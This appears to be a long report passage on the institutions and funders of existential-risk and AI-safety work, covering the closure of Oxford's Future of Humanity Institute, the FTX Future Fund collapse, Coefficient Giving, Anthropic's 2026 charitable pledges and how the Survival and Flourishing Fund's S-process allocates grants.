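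Most of the researchers had no job security. Bostrom hired people on two- or three-year contracts because, Sandberg writes, it is basically impossible to fire anyone at the university. He could take a chance on an unusual candidate and let the contract run out if the hire went badly. FHI offered extensions to only about 30 per cent of the people it hired. In Sandberg's view, the policy favoured people who loved the work over careerists, but it may also have put off good researchers with families to support.

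### Why did Oxford close it?

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and fundraising, though it later allowed some exceptions. An employer that relies on short contracts will lose nearly all its staff within about three years if it can't replace them, and by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. A large part of the £13.3 million was never spent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, one of its last researchers, had learned of the closure a few weeks earlier from a university IT worker who wanted him to return his computer.

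The reasons for FHI's closure are much less clear. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times only that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Asterisk sent the university detailed questions and received the same brief statement. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, noted that the faculty had never made public its reasons for the freeze.

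The fullest explanation therefore comes from FHI's side. Sandberg says bureaucracy gradually suffocated the institute. Staff once counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into their account after the funder and the university had approved it. When donors offered money to expand the Covid forecasting project, the university's procedures made the grant so hard to accept that the expansion never happened. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes Bostrom complaining of a "pressure to conform". Some staff believed that the faculty had set out to throttle the institute and had sabotaged a plan to move it to the physics department. They may be right, but they have published nothing that proves it, and the chair of the faculty declined to comment.

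Criticism from FHI's own staff deserves more weight, because they had little to gain by making it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did FHI serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant, but said it had set the institute back by about a year once it reached the faculty. Sandberg also admits that they put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how people would receive a message.

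According to Bostrom, the university said it closed FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Sandberg says that so much of the 2018 grant went unspent partly because the faculty had limited capacity for hiring. FHI had outgrown the small faculty that housed it and ran its payroll, contracts and travel. Most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, and its director spent little time keeping the faculty happy. Administrative strain is the best supported explanation for the closure, and it doesn't assume that anyone acted in bad faith, but it doesn't explain why the university failed to find the institute another home.

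A scandal could also have affected the final decision, though it can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the scandal. In January 2023 Bostrom learnt that a critic was about to publish an email that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996, so he published it himself with an apology. The email contained a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the scandal had affected its decision and was told it had not.

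Sandberg's report ends with advice for anyone who wants to start another FHI. He values lasting funding with few restrictions above large sums, and recommends administrators who understand what the research is for. He also says a growing institute should replace its informal habits with a proper structure, which he thinks FHI did rather badly. Most of this advice is sensible, but some of it conflicts. He wants long-term stability for the institute but short contracts for its staff, who would then bear most of the risk. One former member doubted that a manager could recreate FHI by copying its structure, since so much depended on having the right people.

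### The institutes that followed

Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to create the next university institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, while he was still at FHI. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, and Ó hÉigeartaigh became its first executive director. The founders' prominence drew press coverage almost at once, which helped persuade MIRI to leave outreach to others. Sandberg calls FHI and the Cambridge centre siblings that took different approaches to similar questions.

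Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 as a small American think tank outside any university. Its early work included research on the danger that a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

The physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Tallinn and others. It is also independent, but it became known for its conferences and grants. It held influential conferences on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017, and FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in its first round of grants. An organisation like this can build capacity without employing many researchers.

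Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018, is the most useful comparison with FHI. It belonged to the same faculty, later worked in the same building and shared some of the same donors. One of these, Open Philanthropy, recommended two grants to GPI totalling almost £2.4 million. Yet GPI went on hiring after FHI could not, so the freeze can't have been a general policy towards research of this kind. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits her predecessor, Hilary Greaves, with creating a community of academics in philosophy and economics. GPI's researchers wrote for academic journals, and other philosophers could more easily see what they were doing.

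The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed anyway, at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page lists 20 workshops, scores of papers and 14 places where graduates of its programme for future economists went next, including Stanford, Chicago and MIT, but gives no reason for the closure. Nobody has documented that Oxford was hostile to GPI or that donors had lost interest, so the closure shows only that better relations with the faculty did not guarantee the institute's survival.

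Some work of this kind has since moved from universities to independent organizations such as Forethought, which seeks money from several of the same donors.

### A university or an independent non-profit?

Affiliation with a university makes strange ideas look more respectable. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom wrote that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule", because odd costumes blend in with the gowns. MIRI found its lack of a university affiliation a handicap in 2013, when it was trying to reach academics and the press. But an affiliated institute depends on its host for this prestige, and the host controls the terms. From 2022 FHI could not even update its own website. MIRI later reached a large public without a university, so affiliation probably matters most to an unknown organisation that needs to persuade scholars.

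Being part of a university causes a research institute the most trouble in hiring. FHI needed people who could work across disciplines, but it had to satisfy appointment panels that included philosophers from outside the institute. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home subject was not philosophy, and that the insistence on conventional academic credentials sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups. Salaries also had to fit Oxford's scale. An independent institute can hire anyone it can pay, but it has no panel to stop a bad appointment, although a panel of philosophers may not be the best judge of candidates in other fields, such as software engineering.

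This is why MIRI could change faster than FHI. MIRI could drop its main research programme and build communications and policy teams over a few years without a faculty's permission. The people who ran FHI could decide just as quickly, but then had to wait for a department to carry out the decision.

Job security at FHI and MIRI is hard to compare. FHI was part of a university, but its posts were temporary by design, and its staff lost them when the faculty stopped renewing contracts. MIRI tries to keep two years' spending in reserve, which gives its employees some warning of trouble, but it also shrank after 2020.

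Peer review is the strongest argument for basing an institute at a university. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Journals are slow, and they would probably have rejected some of FHI's best early ideas. But they also give researchers a reason to publish criticism of their own side. David Thorstad, a researcher at GPI, argued in leading philosophy journals that longtermists had made mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk and had overrated the value of reducing it. Those papers carried the name of GPI, which longtermist donors helped to fund. At MIRI, Thiergart's dissent appeared in a footnote to the strategy she disagreed with, which is more openness than many organisations allow but a weak check on them. FHI's staff found that publishing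 at AI conferences helped to make AI safety credible. Independent researchers can also submit to journals and conferences, but they have no employer who expects them to.

University-based and independent institutes both depend on donors. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given FHI over $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, and MIRI had relied on the same funder. A university may also block an institute's spending, as FHI's did even though donors were willing to pay. An independent institute needs only its donors' consent, but it has no other support if they withdraw.

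A research group can start inside a university and leave later. Dafoe's team spent its first four years under Oxford's name, when the name was probably most useful to it, and left when the faculty's restrictions became too much. It had been independent for three years when FHI closed.

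## Who has paid for the work, and how has that changed?

People who made fortunes in technology have paid for most of the private work on existential risk. In the early 2000s they gave well under a million dollars a year. By 2026 one funder alone expected to give about $1 billion in grants for AI and biosecurity, and people at a single AI company had promised many times that. But promised money has failed to arrive before, when one of the field's two largest donors went bankrupt within days. It therefore matters whether a figure refers to money spent, money promised or shares whose price changes daily.

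### The first patrons

Brian and Sabine Atkins supplied the Singularity Institute's first money, and Peter Thiel later became its best-known backer. Readers of Yudkowsky's essays gave smaller sums, which richer supporters often matched. Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded at Oxford in 2009, asked its members to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. At first these were mostly charities working on global poverty. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, opened the Long-Term Future Fund, which let small donors pool their gifts for work on existential risk.

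Jaan Tallinn has given on a large scale for longer than any other early patron. He came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and sought him out. For several years through 2024, he pledged to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at the year's lowest price. In 2024 that price was $2,100, which made his minimum $42 million, and by his own account he funded $51 million of grants. Much of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025.

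Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, most of them at universities. Open Philanthropy supplied about $1.2 million of this, because there were more good proposals than the institute had planned to fund. The grants let academics work on AI safety without giving up their careers, which was new. Musk helped found OpenAI at the end of the same year and put considerably more money into it.

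The institute received its largest gift by chance in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it a large holding of Shiba Inu. The makers of this joke cryptocurrency had sent him the coins unasked. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, more than sixty times what Musk had given, which made the small non-profit richer than most of its funders.

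### Open Philanthropy

The donors who mattered most over the following decade were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They launched a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, when Moskovitz was still in his twenties. Rich technologists had usually left charity until long after their companies went public, often until they retired. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told the news site Transformer that Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg had changed that norm, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

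Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. Holden Karnofsky co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied nearly all the money, and a professional staff decided where most of it should go.

Open Philanthropy's grants were soon larger than the field was used to. In 2017 it promised OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Much of that money built capacity by paying for staff who could turn to new questions.

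Open Philanthropy also spent heavily on people at the start of their careers. An older programme page lists more than 1,270 capacity-building grants worth over $440 million, an average of roughly $350,000 each. No other funder had a programme of that size, and for several years an organisation that Open Philanthropy turned down had few other funders to approach.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried seemed to have solved that problem. He ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had taken up effective altruism as a student, when MacAskill encouraged him to earn a great deal and give it away. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-run prospects. Its staff hoped to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the fund with a handful of staff, and MacAskill was an adviser.

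The fund gave money away fast. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund gave budgets to over 100 outsiders, called regrantors, who could recommend grants on their own judgement. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The open call accounted for 69 of these, worth $26 million, and the regrantors for 168, worth $31 million. The fund's staff chose the other 25, which came to $73 million, more than half the total. By September the fund had committed about $160 million but had not yet paid all of it.

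On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX had let Alameda use their money and could not pay them back, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would not be able to honour many of its committed grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

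Some grantees had hired people or turned down other offers because they were counting on money that would now never arrive. Others had received their grants and worried that they would have to give them back. In an American bankruptcy, the people in charge of the failed company can try to recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed. They can go back two years, and sometimes further, if the payment was part of a fraud, or if the company was insolvent and received nothing of similar value in return. A donor by definition receives nothing of similar value. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two years.

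That December, FTX's new managers invited recipients to return money voluntarily and reserved the right to sue for it with interest. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded, decided to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several sister projects, eventually agreed to pay about $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's lawyers also went to court to get records of $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Even charities that never had to repay anything needed lawyers, and careful boards could not spend FTX money they still held until they knew whether they could keep it.

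Other funders stepped in quickly, but on a much smaller scale. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered fast decisions, and Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered bridging grants of up to $10,000. But Open Philanthropy, the one large funder left, had itself become poorer, since shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. It paused most new longtermist commitments for some weeks while it worked out how much it could afford. It resumed in January 2023 with a higher bar for grants, at a time when it had many new applicants.

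Effective Ventures later began to split up, and projects such as the careers adviser 80,000 Hours set out to become separate organisations. Separation protects each project from the others' debts, but each then has to pay for its own accountants and board. According to an Associated Press report on KSL, Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A charity can avoid this only if there are other funders to ask.

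### Coefficient Giving and the rest

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to make clear that it was no longer just an arm of Good Ventures. It divided its work into funds that outside donors can join, and its website seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. It told Transformer that it had raised over $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years, but it gave no such figure for AI or biosecurity.

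Coefficient Giving reports that its fund for cross-cutting work on catastrophic risks has made more than 250 grants, worth over $400 million. The older programme page listed over 1,270 grants and $440 million. These are running totals, so they can fall only if what they count changes. Many earlier grants are probably now counted under the separate AI and biosecurity funds, and the new page may also leave out small grants to individuals. The average grant on the new page is about $1.6 million, more than four times the old average. The lower totals don't show that Coefficient has cut back, and its plans for 2026 suggest an expansion.

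Estimates of Coefficient's total giving differ even more. AP reported in November 2026 that it had given more than $8 billion since 2014. Soon after Anthropic raised money in February, Transformer put the Anthropic founders' pledges at $37.8 billion and said this was nearly ten times what Coefficient had given in its history, which implies a total of about $4 billion.

Growth probably explains some of the gap. Coefficient planned about $1 billion of grants on AI and biosecurity in 2026, and in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. Even if both sums were entirely new and counted in full, the total would reach only $6 billion. The rest of the gap may exist because AP's figure for money "directed" includes promises for later years and money that other donors gave on Coefficient's advice, or because Transformer used an old figure. The lower number is the safer guide to what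 had been paid out by early 2026. Both totals include global health and farm animal welfare, so neither measures spending on existential risk alone.

Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project advise donors who want to give large sums to AI safety, as Coefficient does. These three mostly move other people's money, so adding their totals to their clients' totals would count the same dollars twice.

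The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder than any of these. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, then worth around $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, but did not say how it would divide the money or give a deadline for spending it. Only the spending on AI resilience, such as protecting power stations from AI-assisted hackers, would belong in this history.

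Governments were late to fund AI safety. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the institute and several partners launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme of about £15 million. Governments have always spent far more than philanthropists on pandemics, but mostly on natural outbreaks, which are very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

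The figures so far count quite different things:

| Funder | Year | Sum | What the sum counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin | 2005–12 | £1.3 million | Money for the Future of Humanity Institute, part of a far larger gift to Oxford |
| Elon Musk | 2015 | $10 million | Gift to the Future of Life Institute for research grants |
| Open Philanthropy | Around 2020 | Under $30 million a year | Spending on AI safety |
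| Vitalik Buterin | 2021 | About $665 million | Cryptocurrency for the Future of Life Institute, at the institute's valuation |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | About $160 million | Commitments by September, including grants it never paid |
| British government | 2023 | £100 million | First budget of the AI taskforce |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $51 million | Grants that his donations paid for |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | About $34 million | Recommended grants, largely from Tallinn's money |
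| Coefficient Giving, cross-cutting fund | All years to 2026 | Over $400 million | Grants on catastrophic risks outside the AI and biosecurity funds |
| Coefficient Giving, AI and biosecurity | 2026 | About $1 billion | Grants its staff expected to make |
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | 2014–2026 | Over $8 billion | Money "directed", including global health and animal welfare |
| OpenAI Foundation | From 2025 | $25 billion | Promise for medicine and AI resilience, with no end date |

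### How much depends on one funder?

Nobody publishes a total for private spending on existential risk, so estimating Coefficient's share requires a guess at what other donors give. Coefficient's expected spending on AI and biosecurity in 2026 is about $1 billion. If all other private donors together give roughly $250 million, five times what Tallinn gave in 2024, Coefficient's share is $1 billion out of $1.25 billion, or 80 per cent.

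The guess about other donors could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If they give only $100 million, Coefficient's share is 91 per cent, and if they give $500 million, it is 67 per cent. They would have to give $1 billion for it to fall to half. Coefficient's $1 billion is a forecast from a job notice, and some of it will go to projects that have little to do with human extinction. If only $600 million of it counts, and others give $250 million, the share is 71 per cent. Between two-thirds and nine-tenths seems a fair estimate for 2026, unless the OpenAI Foundation spends heavily on AI resilience that year.

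Coefficient's staff decide where this share of the money goes, and the share would stay the same even if half the money came from new donors who joined its funds. Such donors would protect grantees from another fall in Meta's shares, but they wouldn't help a group whose ideas Coefficient's staff dislike. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". On these figures, it already plays such a role in work on AI and biosecurity. Berger was speaking of a future with many more donors, most of whom probably work at AI companies.

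### The Anthropic flotation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, used the company's filing with the American financial regulator to work out what its charitable promises were worth. Any valuation of these gifts needs to state the share price and date it uses, because the price changed considerably within days. The offer price on 18 November was $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Trading began the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The price had dropped to $87.64 by the close on Monday 23 November, and on Tuesday it fell below the offer price, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

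The news site TechCrunch estimated on 19 November that Anthropic's charitable commitments could be worth about $156 billion, at roughly $95 a share. The same shares were worth about $144 billion at Monday's close. The estimate covers a company fund, shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching gifts, but not the founders' personal pledges.

| Source | Value | Share price and date | How firm it is |
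|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | $87.64, 23 November | Shares set aside in a company that Anthropic owns |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $23 billion | About $95, 19 November | Pledges through a staff donation scheme |
| Company match | About $53 billion | About $95, 19 November | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $83, 18 November | Revocable statements of intent |

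Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Public Benefit Fund on 18 October, and the company has since put 846.8 million shares into it. That was 5 per cent of the company, counting existing shares and any that could be issued under agreements in force on 30 June. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

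This money is set aside but has not yet gone to any charity. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose that form so it could switch between different kinds of giving. Unlike an American private foundation, the fund does not have to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year, which on $74 billion would be $3.7 billion. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, points out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund need not give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back.

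Much therefore depends on who controls Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The company has promised more detail on how it will govern the fund but has given no timetable for spending.

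About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch's figures of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matches imply an average match of about 2.3 to one, so longer-serving employees must have pledged roughly two-thirds of the stock. Early employees will have a say over this money far out of proportion to their number.

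Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Lock-up agreements usually make existing shareholders wait before selling after a flotation, but under this prospectus the restrictions lift in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that up to 316 million shares belonging to staff and other insiders could go on sale on the first trading day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. Up to 3 billion become available after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, 17 May, whichever is sooner.

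Even a completed gift may take years to reach anyone who can use it. Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let the donor claim tax relief at once and recommend grants later. The donor can't take the money back, but no law sets a deadline for paying it out.

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. This is the largest promise but also the weakest, because the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Their shares are locked up until November 2027 or the release of that year's third-quarter results, whichever comes first, though they may transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings around May. If $112 billion is 80 per cent of their holdings at the offer price,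 those holdings are worth $140 billion, and the founders could give away at most about $41 billion before the autumn of 2027.

The dollar value of the pledges is a poor measure of generosity. Transformer estimated that they were worth $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By November they were worth three times as much, although the founders still promised the same 80 per cent. A fall in the share price would reduce their value again.

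Sultan and Shah reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, that Anthropic has described about 20 per cent of its shares as dedicated to public purposes. The fund is 5 per cent, and employees' pledges and matches are a little under 5 per cent by TechCrunch's figures. The total approaches 20 per cent only if the founders' pledges, about 8 per cent, are included. If the company counted those pledges, "dedicated" is too strong a word, because they are a large part of the total and the seven founders are free to withdraw them.

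These gifts are probably safer than FTX's were. Anthropic sells a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at the non-profit SecureBio, has pointed out that nobody could claw back donations of shares that employees had earned honestly, even if the whole industry collapsed. (FTX was an early investor in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 to help repay customers.) But a grantee who hires people before pledged money arrives takes the same kind of risk as the Future Fund's grantees did.

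### How much of it will go to existential risk?

Nobody has yet shown how much of the Anthropic money will go to existential risk, and the first signs suggest that much of it will go elsewhere. When the company announced its fund, the example it gave was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told AP in May that she expected the company's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing AI's prosperity around the world, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*

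Most of the company's cash commitments are also for causes other than existential risk. It has pledged $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in non-profits to help those organizations use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of the San Francisco money went to recipients such as a food bank and a winter shelter. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That donation comes closest to work on existential risk, but it is political spending, not charity, and Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for anything similar.

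Anthropic's employees may choose differently. Nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. More than 60 current and former employees have taken Giving What We Can's pledge, according to a *Financial Times* count cited by Dagens PS. That is equivalent to about one in ninety of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff, and some of the 60 have left. But if they joined early, they may hold much of the pledged stock. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, has written that its employees could become a major source of donations for non-profits that might check AI companies' safety claims. Those checking Anthropic would then have a conflict of interest.

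Effective altruists also disagree about what matters most. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influence many donors in technology, told AP that the coming money was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has already arranged to supply many more of them with mobile phones so that it can expand quickly. Animal charities are also preparing for the money.

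A small share of the $144 billion would still be a lot for a field this size. One per cent is $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient expected to spend on AI and biosecurity in 2026. But donors will give the money over years, and matching Coefficient's $1 billion a year for a decade would take about 7 per cent of the total, before any of the founders' money arrives.

Someone would also have to find good uses for the money. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warns that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step". Coefficient gives out an average of more than $10 million a year for each grantmaker. At that rate, giving out another $1 billion a year would take up to 100 more grantmakers.

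## How do donors decide what to fund, alone and together?

A donor who wants to give away $10 million a year can't read every application, so most large donors let others do much of the choosing. They hire staff, give through a pooled fund, give individuals budgets to distribute, or consult an adviser. The method they choose affects how long applicants wait and whether an unusual project has any chance of being funded.

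### Who does the choosing?

Large foundations mostly rely on programme staff. At Coefficient Giving, for example, Eli Rose directs the programme that builds capacity for work on catastrophic risks. A programme officer typically reads an application or seeks out a promising group, talks to people who know its work, and writes a case for or against a grant. A senior colleague then approves or rejects the grant. The process can take weeks or months.

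Staff also need a standard for when a grant is good enough. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) describes Open Philanthropy's early standard. Staff kept total grants to about 5 per cent of the donors' available capital a year, a share they expected to raise later. They compared each grant with giving the same money to extremely poor people. A grant that mainly benefited Americans had to return about 100 times its cost, because they assumed a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to a very poor household. They were more lenient in fields they were still learning about. They also allowed for exit grants, which give a group time to adjust when its funder leaves.

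One reader asked how cash transfers could be a benchmark for global catastrophic risks when people disagree so much about how likely the catastrophes are. The comparison is hard because a malaria charity can at least estimate its cost per life saved, while a programme officer who funds a course on AI governance has to rely mostly on her own judgement.

Pooled funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund leave grant decisions to a small committee, whose members often have other jobs. Usually one member investigates an application, and the others score or challenge that member's recommendation. Members who work in the field can judge a technical proposal better than most foundation staff, but they may be slow to respond when there are many applications.

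In regranting, a funder gives individuals budgets to distribute, as the FTX Future Fund did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises Jaan Tallinn on his giving, has a similar programme called Speculation Grants. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) wrote that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. By February 2025, about 40 "speculators" had budgets averaging around $500,000, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. A speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, but applicants aren't guaranteed an answer by any particular date.

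SFF adjusts these budgets according to how well speculators choose. In its example, Alice spends $50,000 of her $200,000 budget on one grant. The evaluators in SFF's next main round think the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had done as much good as the round's most valuable one. Tallinn has set a multiplier of three, so Alice gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000. This rewards good judgement only if the evaluators are right, but they score the grant months after she makes it, often before anyone can tell whether it worked. Alice may still fund projects she expects them to dislike, but her budget will shrink.

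Advisers such as Longview leave the decision to the donor. They find out what she cares about, investigate possible grants and make recommendations, and she can take a day or a year to decide. She usually bases her decision on the adviser's report and how much she trusts the adviser. If ten clients of the same adviser fund a project, they may therefore look like ten independent donors when only one person has investigated it.

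Any of these kinds of funder can also hold an open call, to which anyone can apply. Open calls can find people no grantmaker has met, but someone has to read the applications. Only about 4 per cent of the applications to the Future Fund's open call led to a grant, and reading all 1,700 at an hour each would have taken one person most of a year.

Money can also pass through several of these procedures in turn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends $522,000 for Longview itself, $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes its own grants, and $90,000 for Manifund, which runs a regranting programme.

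### How does the S-process turn opinions into grants?

The main procedure of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the S-process, short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Evaluators called recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good a first dollar to each applicant would do, and how the value of each further dollar declines. An app turns these estimates into grants.

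Suppose there is one recommender, with $150,000 to give. She thinks the first dollar to applicant A is worth 10, and that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to 0 at $200,000. For applicant B, it falls from 6 to 0 over the same range. The first $80,000 should all go to A, because until then another dollar to A is worth more than 6. After that, she should divide the money so that the next dollar is worth the same to both. If A receives *a* dollars and B receives the rest, this means:

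10 − *a*/20,000 = 6 − 3(150,000 − *a*)/100,000

The solution is $106,250 for A and $43,750 for B. Another dollar would then be worth about 4.69 to either, so she can't do better by moving money between them.

The calculation depends on how accurate the curves are. If they are right, her division does 4 per cent more good than giving each applicant $75,000. But if money for A is really worth half what she thought, the even split does about 7 per cent more good than hers. Recommenders should therefore probably spend their time finding out whether a project is any good, and very little of it on the exact shape of its curve.

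A real round has several recommenders, and Tallinn draws a curve for each, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. The simulated money goes to the recommender whose next dollar he values most, and then to the applicant that recommender values most. The recommenders discuss applications in a series of meetings and can revise their curves until the last meeting ends. Tallinn can adjust the results and make other grants, as he did when he gave money to MIT on his own initiative alongside an earlier Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

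The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve recommenders in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six were on the main track, three on a "Freedom" track concerned with AI and concentrated power, and three on a "Fairness" track concerned with AI and disempowered people. About a tenth of the $34.3 million followed an average of all twelve recommenders' curves. The rest followed individual recommenders, because SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

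Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) depend heavily on who the recommenders are and how much Tallinn trusts them. SFF had expected the Freedom track to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but the track's three members directed $14 million, or about $4.7 million each. Main-track members averaged $2.5 million and Fairness members $0.6 million. MIRI's recommended funding rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.6 million in 2025, nearly all of it from the Freedom track. Recommended funding for MATS, the research training programme in Berkeley, fell from $639,000 to $289,000, although the round as a whole grew by 80 per cent. Applicants' plans and needs also change from year to year, so the recommenders don't explain all of these differences. But SFF encourages rejected applicants to try again because different people will read their applications.

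According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, applicants also need a speculation grant from one of the speculators to guarantee that the recommenders will consider their application, and even then the recommenders need only skim it. The grant counts as an advance on whatever the round recommends, and the applicant keeps the full amount if the recommendation is smaller. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, had been due $289,000 from the 2025 round but already had a speculation grant of $433,911.

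A full funding round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes six to eight months. SFF gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't fund, and it generally doesn't track what its grantees do afterwards. The lack of tracking is a missed opportunity, because SFF is one of the few grantmakers that record numerical estimates, which could later be compared with results.

### Why might donors wait for each other?

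Suppose two donors think a charity deserves $1 million, and either would give the full amount alone. Each would rather the other paid, so she can spend her own million on something else. If both wait, the charity may have to lay off its staff even though both donors wanted it funded.

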